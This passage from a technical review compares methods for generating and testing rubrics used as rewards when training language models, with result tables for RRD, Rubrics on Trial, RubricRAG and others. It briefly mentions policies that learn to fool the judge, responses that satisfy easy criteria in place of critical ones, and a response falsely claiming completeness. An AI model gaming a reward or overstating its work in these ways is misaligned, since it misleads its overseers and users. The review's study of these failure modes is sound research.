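| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 27.4% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 31.3% |

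The three methods with the longest rubrics have the highest coverage, but even they miss about half of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CheckEval leads because its questions start from general qualities chosen by people.

The precision figures make the generated criteria look worse than they are. A generated criterion counts as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human-written one, so a sensible criterion can go unmatched. Most generated criteria have no human counterpart, but perhaps only a fifth are irrelevant. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to its prompt, it put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements.

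Furuhashi and colleagues found more overlap on InFoBench, perhaps because its experts worked mainly from stated requirements, which a model can also list.

### Bad criteria or a careless judge?

A judge can choose the wrong response because the rubric lacks the deciding criterion or contains a misguided one, or because the judge misapplies a good criterion. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues had both people and Gemini judge the same 100 pairs of responses, once with human-written rubrics and once with Gemini's.

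| Who judged | With human rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric changes accuracy by about 30 points, whoever applies it, while changing the judge changes it by 7 to 9 points. With 100 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the rubric's effect is clear but the judge's is less certain. The experiment doesn't include people judging without a rubric. If they would have scored well above 61%, Gemini's rubrics made them less accurate.

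Some of the judges' mistakes with human rubrics are easy to recognise. One rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that a response lacked it but still preferred that response for its explanation. A script that adds up the verdicts would prevent this, because the judge would no longer make the final choice.

A script would repeat another of the judge's mistakes, though. A prompt asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both responses failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this an error because some criteria were essential and the judge treated them all as equal. A reward equal to the share of criteria met also gives all criteria the same weight for every response.

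### What the generated rubrics miss

Many of the missing criteria concern whether the response should do what the prompt literally asks. One user wanted Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this and state which cases it supports. The model's rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement and also required particular software libraries. It therefore favoured a response that falsely claimed to be complete.

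Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% beat one that asked. In both cases, the model's rubric was written as if the prompt were complete and the request possible.

Models also have trouble deciding which criteria matter most. Claude Haiku rated each criterion's strictness and necessity, and the correlation between the two was 0.31 for human criteria and 0.13 for model-written ones. Experts tended to be stricter about important points, and models showed little of this tendency. The average necessity ratings were similar, at 3.83 out of 5 for human criteria and 3.68 for model-written ones.

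Other criteria require knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues class criteria based on legal statutes or financial guidelines as knowledge-grounded and separate them from criteria based on the task. A more capable generator may already have learned the relevant standards, while a weaker one can retrieve them from rubrics that experts wrote for similar prompts or from published advice. Neither approach needs a reference answer to the new prompt.

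### Borrowing rubrics from similar prompts

One HealthBench user is in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit and asks what to do about complications. The physicians' rubric includes working with the staff to arrange transport, and it penalizes advice to perform manoeuvres that a person in labour can't do on herself. The rubric Qwen3-14B wrote from the prompt alone included warning signs and transfer to a hospital in general terms, but missed much of this practical detail.

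*RubricRAG*, by Dhole and Eugene Agichtein at Emory University (2026), searches a collection of prompts for the 20 most similar to the new one and gives the generator those prompts and their physician-written rubrics as examples. The table compares this with simpler methods on 300 HealthBench prompts. The table's similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines coverage and precision, based on a small model's comparison of the generated criteria with the physicians'. The correlation is between the scores that the same responses receive under the generated rubrics and under the physicians' rubrics.

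| What the generator receives | Similarity | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Prompt and random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Prompt and similar examples, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Prompt and similar examples, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Retrieval gave the best results, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. Random examples also helped, in a test where the generator reasoned before writing. With reasoning on in both cases, choosing similar examples instead of random ones raised the correlation by only 0.029. Turning reasoning off for retrieval raised it by another 0.050.

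Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' from 56% to 42%. These figures depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, 9% of the prompt-only criteria and 3% of the retrieval-based ones had no match. Retrieval also produced more near-duplicates, which make a weighted sum count the same requirement twice.

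Examples may have helped partly by correcting the basic mistake of subtracting points for good behaviour. Qwen's prompt-only rubric for the woman in labour gives −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", and five of the rubric's ten criteria have the same fault. Its positive points add up to 17 and its negative points to −17, so a response that meets all ten criteria scores zero. Across the 300 prompts, responses averaged −0.035 with prompt-only rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians'. Even random examples raised the average to 0.397.

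Dhole also trained a generator with GRPO, using a reward based mostly on similarity to the physicians' rubrics. Similarity rose to 0.551, but the correlation of scores fell to 0.331, below that of the prompt-only rubrics. A rubric can therefore resemble an expert's and still produce quite different scores.

*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) builds on the retrieval idea by drafting a rubric from past cases and then revising each criterion using the cases it came from.

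### Searching the web for advice

Retrieving rubrics works only if experts have already written some for similar prompts. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) draws on published advice instead. For a prompt that asks for an academic talk on coffee and research productivity, GPT-4o mini writes search queries such as "what are the key components of an academic talk". It rates the resulting pages for expertise and relevance and summarises the best five for each query. It then combines the summaries, rewrites them as criteria for the prompt, and ranks the criteria by relevance.

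The researchers measured how many human-written or human-verified criteria each method recovered on three sets of writing tasks.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Human criteria recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the prompt | 7 | 28% |
| Web advice alone | 25 | 50% |
| Asking a model for 30 criteria | 30 | 62% |
| Asking a model for 60 criteria | 60 | 69% |
| Web advice and the model's 30 criteria | 55 | 74% |

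Web advice raises coverage by 5 points over a model-written list of similar length, but writing more criteria raises it more. These long lists would take a lot of compute in training. With 16 responses per prompt, 55 criteria require 880 verdicts each time a prompt comes up, about seven times as many as Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics would.

The web criteria are harder to satisfy, so they could help distinguish between responses. GPT-4o's initial responses met 57% of them, compared with 65% of the model's own criteria and 79% of those from splitting up the prompt. After GPT-4o revised its responses, they met about 90% of each kind.

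Annotators found the web criteria less obvious than the model's own but also less useful, rating their usefulness 2.46 out of 3, compared with 2.67 for the model's. Criteria made by splitting up the prompt scored 2.94. Conventional advice on academic talks may not suit a particular speaker, but a policy trained on it would learn to follow it anyway. Wadhwa and colleagues left uses such as training to future work.

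### Criteria that tell two good responses apart

Sun and colleagues argue that the main problem with self-written rubrics is that they aim to describe general virtues, such as clarity and completeness. These resemble the vacuous criteria that Liu and colleagues criticise. A better rubric would focus on what separates two decent responses, such as whether a necessary safety warning is present.

Their remedy is to learn criteria from preferences in advance. GPT-OSS-120B reads about 36,600 prompts from HelpSteer3, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better. These go into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any response. The method then compares responses a and b with the formula

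F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is criterion i's relevance to the prompt, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict on which response meets it better. A positive F favours a, and a negative F favours b. Training adjusts α and w so that preferred responses win by a clear margin. The researchers then find pairs with a small or negative margin, have a model write plausible but inferior responses to the same prompts, and derive new criteria from them. They do three rounds of training in all.

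With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1% scored with human-written rubrics. The same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with four other judges.

Tests that removed parts of the method only partly support the researchers' diagnosis. When they asked for criteria that describe a good response instead of ones that separate two responses, accuracy fell to 73.5%, still 14.5 points higher than with the judge's own rubrics. When they kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Learning each criterion's weight therefore seems to matter more than how the request for criteria is worded.

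Some details make the 82.8% hard to interpret. The method scored 81.5% with only one criterion per prompt. Criteria specific to code or science made up just 34 of the 45,693 selections recorded on RubricBench, although almost half of the pairs are about those subjects. It's unclear how general criteria could identify the better program so often. HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples with overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of people who labelled some of the test pairs. On three other benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, against 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric.

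### Human rubrics are selections too

The learned bank and the human rubrics had almost the same accuracy but often disagreed. The bank alone was right on 152 pairs, and the human rubrics alone were right on 155. In one pair, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and gave the higher score to a long email with unrequested topics, while the bank gave it to the short email people preferred.

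The bank had its own kinds of errors. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the bank ranked a list of suggestions above the revised text because it had no criterion for whether the response did the task. RLCF's checklists had the same gap when policies wrote overviews instead of answers.

Both methods failed on 42 pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute 18 of these to personal taste and 19 to criteria the judge couldn't apply reliably, and they think people probably chose the wrong response in the other 5.

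A human rubric contains the criteria that a few people thought of and agreed on. Because RubricBench's reviewer kept only consensus criteria, a model that generated a criterion only one expert had listed would get no credit for it. Wadhwa and colleagues warn against treating human lists as a gold standard for a similar reason. Expert rubrics also vary in quality. *Rubricon* (2026) reviewed many of them before comparing generated rubrics with expert ones, and excluded many datasets as a result.

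Agreement with human rubrics is also a poor guide to how well a rubric will work in training. On HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues got almost the same result from training with GPT-4o's prompt-only rubrics as with human ones, whereas the gap on RubricBench is 26 points. The two comparisons use different tasks, measures and responses. RubricBench consists largely of pairs chosen to be difficult or deceptive, whereas a policy's early responses to a prompt tend to share a style and may differ in more obvious ways. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric, its responses may become more like RubricBench's deceptive ones, which look good but miss what the user needs.

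## RRD and Rubrics on Trial: testing criteria before they are used

RubricBench exposed faults in model-written rubrics by comparing them with human ones. Two methods from 2026 look for such faults without human rubrics, by checking each criterion on a few responses before anyone grades or trains with it. RRD (recursive rubric decomposition), from Meta, uses sample responses from ordinary models. In *Rubrics on Trial*, a model writes new responses for each test.

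### How RRD splits and filters criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start with candidate-based generation. The generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a list of yes/no criteria. A judge then checks each response against each criterion. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the generator writes two narrower ones.

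Suppose all eight emails to the landlord ask for the repair. A criterion that checks for this request can't distinguish between them, so the generator might add one about naming the rooms without heat and another about asking for a repair date. RRD tests the new criteria the same way and splits any that more than two emails meet.

New criteria must also pass two filters. The first removes any criterion that contradicts another on the list or has at least 70% of its meaning covered by an existing one. The second removes any criterion that favours responses from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over those from GPT-4o, on the assumption that a sound criterion should favour the stronger model.

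This assumption can fail. If GPT-4o's email runs to 130 words and the small model's to 80, only the small model's meets the 100-word limit, and RRD would discard the limit even though the tenant set it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer the weaker model's response where brevity or caution matters, and recommend turning the filter off in such domains.

The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round. The judge checks criteria one at a time, so scoring eight responses in training would take about 160 verdicts instead of 59.

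RRD has a low threshold for splitting and splits even a criterion that only four of eight samples meet. Such a criterion separates 16 of the 28 possible pairs of samples, the most any criterion can, compared with 12 for a criterion that two samples meet and 7 for one that a single sample meets. The narrower criteria that replace it may describe features that only one or two samples happen to have. By contrast, the instructions to the generator suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria.

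### Near-duplicates and their weights

More criteria help only if they add new information. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong response from a pair. In the simplest case, all m criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The bound is then

exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

where μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and σ² measures its noise. The quantity m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] acts as the number of independent criteria. With no correlation, 20 criteria count as 20. With a correlation of 0.5, seven criteria count as 1.75 and 20 count as 1.9, and no list of any length can count as more than 2.

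Equal weights make this worse when only some criteria overlap. Suppose a rubric for the email has three criteria: it is polite, its tone is courteous, and it gives times for access. The first two are near-duplicates but account for two-thirds of the reward. A polite email without access times therefore earns 0.67, while a curt one that includes them earns 0.33.

RRD sets the weights with the formula

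w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts, which records how much each criterion's verdicts vary and how much any two vary together, and **1** is a column of ones. This is a form of whitening, which converts the verdicts into uncorrelated scores and weights those scores equally.

Suppose all three criteria have a variance of 1, the two about manners have a correlation of 0.9, and the one about access is independent of both. The formula gives each manners criterion a weight of 1/√1.9, or about 0.73, and the access criterion a weight of 1. The table shows these weights as shares of the reward.

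| Criterion | Equal weights | Whitened, correlation 0.9 | Whitened, correlation approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 33.3% | 29.6% | 29.3% |
| Courteous tone | 33.3% | 29.6% | 29.3% |
| Times for access | 33.3% | 40.8% | 41.4% |

The near-duplicates' combined share falls from 67% to 59%, so the polite email without access times still wins, 0.59 to 0.41. Even if the two criteria always gave the same verdict, together they would keep almost 59% of the weight, not the 50% appropriate for one criterion out of two. If all three criteria were equally informative, the best weights under the paper's own theory would be proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, which would reduce the duplicates' share to 51%. Without labelled preferences, Shen and colleagues don't know how informative each criterion is, so they assume that the information is spread evenly across the whitened scores.

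The formula has other effects a developer might not want. It gives more weight to criteria that nearly all responses meet or nearly all fail. If half of all responses meet one criterion and 98% meet another, and the two are independent, the second gets about 3.6 times the weight of the first. Two criteria can also have correlated verdicts because good emails tend to meet both. The theory concerns only correlation from shared errors, but it's impossible to tell the two causes apart from verdicts without labels. Estimating Σ also takes many responses. For 20 criteria, an estimate from only eight samples would have no inverse, so the formula couldn't use it without some smoothing.

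Other methods deal with overlap during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria so that the policy doesn't overfit to them. If each criterion has a 30% chance of being left out, both copies of a duplicated requirement will be absent only 9% of the time. The paper therefore proposes grouping similar criteria and leaving out the whole group together, so that the requirement is absent 30% of the time.

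*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses criteria that depend on one another. For example, an email that gives no access times can't meet the criterion that its access times be precise enough for a repairer to book. The paper's method, GEAR, builds a graph of these dependencies and uses it to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up.

### Better judgments, with help from a stronger model

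Shen and colleagues tested RRD on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where GPT-4o wrote both responses, and on PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has about 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each served as both generator and judge. *Chasing the Tail*, one of the baselines, is an earlier method that refines a rubric by looking for differences between high-quality responses. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

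| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
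| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Unrefined rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 12.7 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may have contributed to this drop, as well as bad criteria. A response wins only if its score is strictly higher, and two responses to the same prompt will often tie on a short list of yes/no criteria. If ties count as errors, a rubric's accuracy can fall below 50% even if it doesn't favour the worse response. Longer lists and uneven weights produce fewer ties, which may account for some of RRD's advantage.

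Prompt-only rubrics don't always do harm. In the July version of *Rubrics on Trial*, rubrics that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote directly from the prompt scored 82.9% on JudgeBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and half credit for ties. On RubricBench, self-written rubrics made little difference or helped slightly.

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, showing the generator sample responses raised accuracy from 42.9% by 23.9 points, which was most of the total gain. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 more, and whitened weights another 3.3. On PPE, the same steps added 9.5, 6.5 and 2.5 points. The JudgeBench figures are less reliable than the PPE ones because each accuracy comes from 350 pairs and has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

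The source of the samples mattered just as much. Whitened RRD scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when GPT-4o wrote all eight samples, 72.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and 73.3% with the usual mixture. Samples from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B gave 60.3%. JudgeBench's preferred responses are the objectively correct ones, so Gemini's answers may have worked as unofficial reference answers. With only GPT-4o's samples, RRD's advantage over GPT-4o with no rubric shrinks from 17.7 points to 6.7.

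Shen and colleagues also varied the number of rejections that ends the loop. Raising it from 15 to 20 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights, so whitened weights seem to limit the harm from extra criteria. The main results use 15, which scored best on the same test.

### RRD rubrics as a training reward

Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 WildChat prompts. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses. The table gives overall scores on BiGGen Bench, which tests general abilities using criteria for each task, and on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations.

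| Reward used in training | Qwen3, BiGGen | Qwen3, HealthBench | Llama, BiGGen | Llama, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubric written with samples | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

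Whitened RRD improved on the unrefined rubric by 2.1 to 4.2 points in all four comparisons. The results have no error estimates, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. On BiGGen Bench, refinement made the largest difference in safety. Training on the unrefined rubric lowered the safety score from 75.9 to 71.1 for Qwen3 and from 70.1 to 61.0 for Llama, whereas whitened RRD raised it to 79.5 and 70.9. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained on prompt-only rubrics, so it can't show how much RRD improves on those.

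In the paper, Qwen3's reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by only 10% to 20% with the other rubrics. But each method's gain was measured on its own rubric, so the comparison mainly shows that RRD's criteria were harder to meet at first. A reward can't exceed its maximum, so a policy whose reward grows by 160% must have started below 39% of the maximum. A policy that already meets 85% of an easy rubric can improve by at most 18%.

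### Thirty criteria for a short email

The paper's example rubrics show what repeated splitting can do. In one example from PPE, a user wants the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service, focused on the money the service makes for the customer. The first draft of the rubric has seven sensible criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical jargon and implementation details.

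The refined rubric has 30 criteria. It rewards a metaphor, a case study, statistics, an outline of the process, and a mention of technologies such as caching and content delivery networks. It no longer includes the 100-word limit or the ban on implementation details, and keeps only one vague criterion about concise language. Two criteria reward a claim about search-engine rankings, so with equal weights that claim counts twice as much as the brevity the user asked for.

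A rubric like this can still agree with people's judgments of existing responses, perhaps because the better of two emails often contains more of the selling points. Used as a reward, it would encourage the policy to include as many selling points as possible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, and a list of 30 criteria has many easy ones. Still, Qwen3's score for instruction following on BiGGen Bench rose from 76.4 to 82.6 after training with whitened RRD, so the training didn't make the policy ignore instructions in general.

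Other examples have similar problems. For a request for an essay about monkeys, the final rubric has 33 criteria, mostly about facts and themes, but no longer includes the one that required an essay with an introduction, body and conclusion. For a puzzle whose answer is that there are still ten apples, refinement adds two criteria that reward storytelling. Shen and colleagues warn that splitting criteria too far can produce ones about stylistic quirks in the samples, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to prevent this.

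A law question shows the opposite problem, a missing criterion. The user asks the model to choose one of ten options and repeat its letter five times. The refined criteria cover the legal reasoning but not the letter or the repetition. The generator's instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but they also say that a criterion should contain the fact it checks.

### Putting one criterion on trial

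RRD shows that a criterion separates the sampled responses, but not whether a good response needs to meet it. *Rubrics on Trial* tests this with a trial, which generates responses that differ in the criterion and judges which is better. The paper's July version works from the prompt alone and starts with an empty rubric. A model proposes either a new criterion or a split of an existing compound one, and every proposed criterion has to pass a trial.

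Suppose the proposed criterion is that the email offers the landlord Thursday morning for a visit. The model writes four emails that must all meet the criteria already on the list.

| Email | How the model writes it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| a⁺ | Writes the best email it can that meets the new criterion | Offers Thursday morning |
| a⁻ | Makes the smallest edit to a⁺ that breaks the criterion | Offers no time |
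| b⁻ | Starts again and writes the best email it can that fails the criterion | Offers Friday afternoon |
| b⁺ | Makes the smallest edit to b⁻ that meets the criterion | Offers Thursday morning instead |

A checker confirms that each email meets or fails the right criteria. A judge then compares a⁺ with a⁻ and b⁺ with b⁻, in both orders, without seeing the rubric or knowing which email is supposed to be better. Here the judge should prefer a⁺ to a⁻, because a⁻ has lost something useful, but find b⁺ and b⁻ equally good. The method then rejects the criterion as over-specific.

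| a⁺ and a⁻ | b⁺ and b⁻ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a⁺ better | b⁺ better | Accept |
| a⁺ better | Equal | Reject as over-specific |
| Equal | Equal | Reject as optional or a matter of style |
| Either pair favours the email that fails the criterion | | Reject as harmful |

If the order of presentation changes the judge's choice, or only the second pair favours the criterion, the method rebuilds the unclear pair and tries again, leaving the criterion out if the result stays unclear. It records why each proposal failed. After a proposal fails because Friday works as well as Thursday, the model could next propose that the email offer a time when the tenant is at home.

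The second pair matters because edits can make a criterion look better than it is. The October revision of *Rubrics on Trial* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about prime numbers. The proposed criterion requires the response to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing those steps from a⁺ leaves only the letter of the answer, so the judge prefers a⁺ for its explanation. But b⁻ explains the answer in a single sentence, and splitting that sentence into two steps to make b⁺ doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

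The same design should keep out exact duplicates. If the rubric already requires politeness, the model can't write an email that fails "courteous tone" and still meets the existing criterion, so the trial has no valid pair. Criteria that overlap only partly can still pass, and they all have equal weight.

The trial doesn't catch criteria that nearly every response meets. A model can write a rude email when told to, and the judge will prefer the polite version in both pairs, so politeness passes. But if the policy's emails are all polite, the criterion gives GRPO nothing to learn from. RRD would catch this because its samples come from models writing normally. But RRD might keep the Thursday criterion if only two samples offered that day. The two methods catch different faults, so a developer could run both.

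### What changed between July and October

The July version claims only that tested rubrics agree better with preferences between existing responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the rubrics for every method that works from the prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses. The table gives accuracy on two of the seven test sets and the average over all seven. Rubric-ARM-8B, a model trained to write rubrics, had the highest average of the three such models compared.

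| Method | JudgeBench | RubricBench | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 82.9 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| TICK | 91.2 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| RocketEval | 83.2 | 58.3 | 76.5 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 76.7 | 54.9 | 74.7 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 88.6 | 61.2 | 80.4 |

*Rubrics on Trial* scored highest on every set except JudgeBench, where TICK scored 2.7 points higher with a list written in one pass. Its 61.2% on RubricBench is far below the 82.6% that judges averaged with human rubrics in the original study, although the judges and possibly the treatment of ties differ. The July version includes no reinforcement learning. It also has no experiments that remove parts of the method, so it is unclear which part produced the gain.

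The October revision has a more ambitious aim, which is to predict which rubric would train the better policy. It assumes that training makes the policy always meet the rubric and otherwise changes it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The trained policy then writes the same responses as the original one, in the same proportions, except that those failing the rubric have disappeared. Adding a criterion changes the average quality by

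(1 − p)Δ

where p is the share of responses meeting the current rubric that already meet the new criterion, and Δ is the average difference in quality between those that meet it and those that don't. If 30% of such emails give access times, and these are 10 points better on a 100-point scale, adding the criterion raises average quality by 7 points. If 98% are polite and the rude ones are 10 points worse, adding politeness raises it by only 0.2.

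The trial estimates whether Δ is positive but doesn't measure p, so a politeness criterion can pass. The theorem treats a response as either meeting a criterion or not, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns to fool the judge. Δ concerns responses the policy would write, but in the experiments a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the test responses and tries to make them as good as possible.

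The method has also changed. In October, the model that proposes criteria sees the prompt and three answers to it, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes beforehand. The proposals therefore no longer come from the prompt alone, though the method still needs no outside data or human labels. The loop runs for at most ten rounds and stops early if the rubric goes five rounds without changing.

New experiments support the second pair of responses. On RM-Bench, where the worse response can be made longer or given more formatting, removing the b⁺ and b⁻ comparison made the rubrics more vulnerable to these superficial advantages in every domain. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the complete method scored 78.8% on JudgeBench, against 67.3% for direct generation, and also beat it with four other judges. The July and October percentages aren't comparable because the models that wrote and applied the rubrics changed.

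The revision also reports results for policies trained with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The table gives their scores on HealthBench-Hard, averaged over five qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Qwen3-4B's starting score is much lower than in Shen and colleagues' results because the scoring differs.

| Rubric used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
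|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 25.1 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Direct generation | 25.9 | 29.8 | 36.6 |
| TICK | 25.6 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| RocketEval | 26.7 | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 26.9 | 31.7 | 37.1 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 27.5 | 31.8 | 37.7 |

Direct generation improved the policies by 0.8 to 0.9 points, and *Rubrics on Trial* by 2.0 to 2.8. This is some evidence that testing the criteria makes them better rewards, including on medical questions that the policies weren't trained on. But the lead over the best alternative is only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement was in communication and completeness. Qwen2.5-7B's completeness score rose by 5.4 points, but its accuracy rose by only 0.5, while the policy trained with RocketEval gained 2.2 points in accuracy.

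### Expanding the question instead

Testing criteria can remove bad ones, but it can't add ones that nobody proposed. Qworld, a 2026 method by Gao, Su and colleagues, tries to supply these missing criteria. According to *Rubrics on Trial*, it expands a question over several rounds into scenarios, then perspectives, and finally detailed yes/no criteria.

For the email to the landlord, one scenario might be that the landlord agrees to the repair at once. The perspectives might then include the tenant's, the landlord's and the repairer's. The repairer's perspective suggests a criterion about access times, which a model that only breaks down the wording of the request would miss. In another scenario, the landlord might refuse, leading to criteria about legal rights that would make a polite first email sound like a threat.

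*Rubrics on Trial* criticises Qworld and similar methods for accepting criteria without testing whether they improve a response. The access criterion should pass such a test, and the legal rights criterion should fail. A tree like Qworld's could propose criteria, and trials could then remove the bad ones. Each criterion would need four new responses and at least four comparisons, so testing a large tree would take a lot of compute.

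### When one model writes both the criteria and the responses

In the October experiments, the trials in *Rubrics on Trial* use one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to propose the criteria, write and edit the responses, and compare them. If the model doesn't propose a criterion about access times, for example, the trials won't reveal the omission.

A shared mistake is harder to notice because the trial appears to confirm it. For example, the bicarbonate dose is 150 mEq by one accepted calculation and 250 mEq by another. Suppose the model can derive only the first and proposes that a response must give about 150 mEq. It then has to write b⁻, a good answer that fails this criterion. Its instructions are to look for a valid alternative, but it can't find one, so it writes a dose it would itself grade as wrong. As the judge, it then picks b⁺ for giving 150 mEq, and the over-specific criterion passes.

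Repeating the comparison doesn't help with this kind of error. If the judge made independent mistakes 10% of the time, it would choose wrongly in all four comparisons only once in 10,000 trials. But a judge that has no information about the second calculation will make the same mistake every time. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that when scoring uses many criteria, independent errors average out, but systematic or correlated ones don't.

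In the RRD experiments, GPT-4o's rubrics scored about 10 points higher on JudgeBench with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro than with its own. Gemini is also the stronger model, so the gain may come more from its better answers than from its independence. A test with a second model of equal ability would separate the two explanations. *Rubrics on Trial* also calls for tests with more model families and with human evaluation.

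Another possibility is to add information from outside the rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) notes that reweighting criteria can't recover a quality the rubric omits, so it also uses a reward model trained on human preferences. It uses a different form of whitening to remove the part of the reward model's score that the criteria already explain, and adds only the remainder to the reward. If people tend to prefer emails with access times, the remainder could reward those emails even though no criterion mentions access times. It could also contain the reward model's biases, such as a preference for longer responses, unless the criteria happen to account for them.

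## EvoLM: training the model that writes the criteria

RRD and *Rubrics on Trial* test criteria separately for every prompt, so each new rubric needs extra responses and comparisons. Developers can instead gather evidence about useful criteria in advance and train the generator on it. The trained generator then writes each rubric in one pass, from the prompt alone. Rubric generators have plenty of room to improve. On RubricBench, judges were 26 points less accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human-written ones.

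To train a rubric generator, developers must be able to tell good rubrics from bad ones. They could have experts write rubrics for it to imitate, but these are expensive. Most methods instead assess a rubric by its effect, such as whether it gives the better of two responses the higher score. Developers then still need a way to decide which response is better.

### OpenRubrics: learning from labelled pairs

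*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from existing datasets and uses a model to write criteria from them by contrastive generation. Some criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit requirements, and others are principles, which describe less obvious qualities of a good response.

One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both meet the hard rule that the sentence must be negative, but only the preferred response follows the principle of keeping the original structure and key components.

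The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model chooses the preferred response. A useless rubric would pass this filter half the time by chance, and more often if the model can recognise the better response without the rubric. The filter therefore removes misleading rubrics but lets many weak ones through. In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues give the dataset's size as 35,700 instructions.

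Many of the preference labels come from software, although EvoLM describes them as human. For one set of instruction-following prompts, programs check which responses meet the constraints. For the science and medical prompts, two reward models rank responses from several language models, so a generator trained on the resulting pairs can inherit a reward model's biases.

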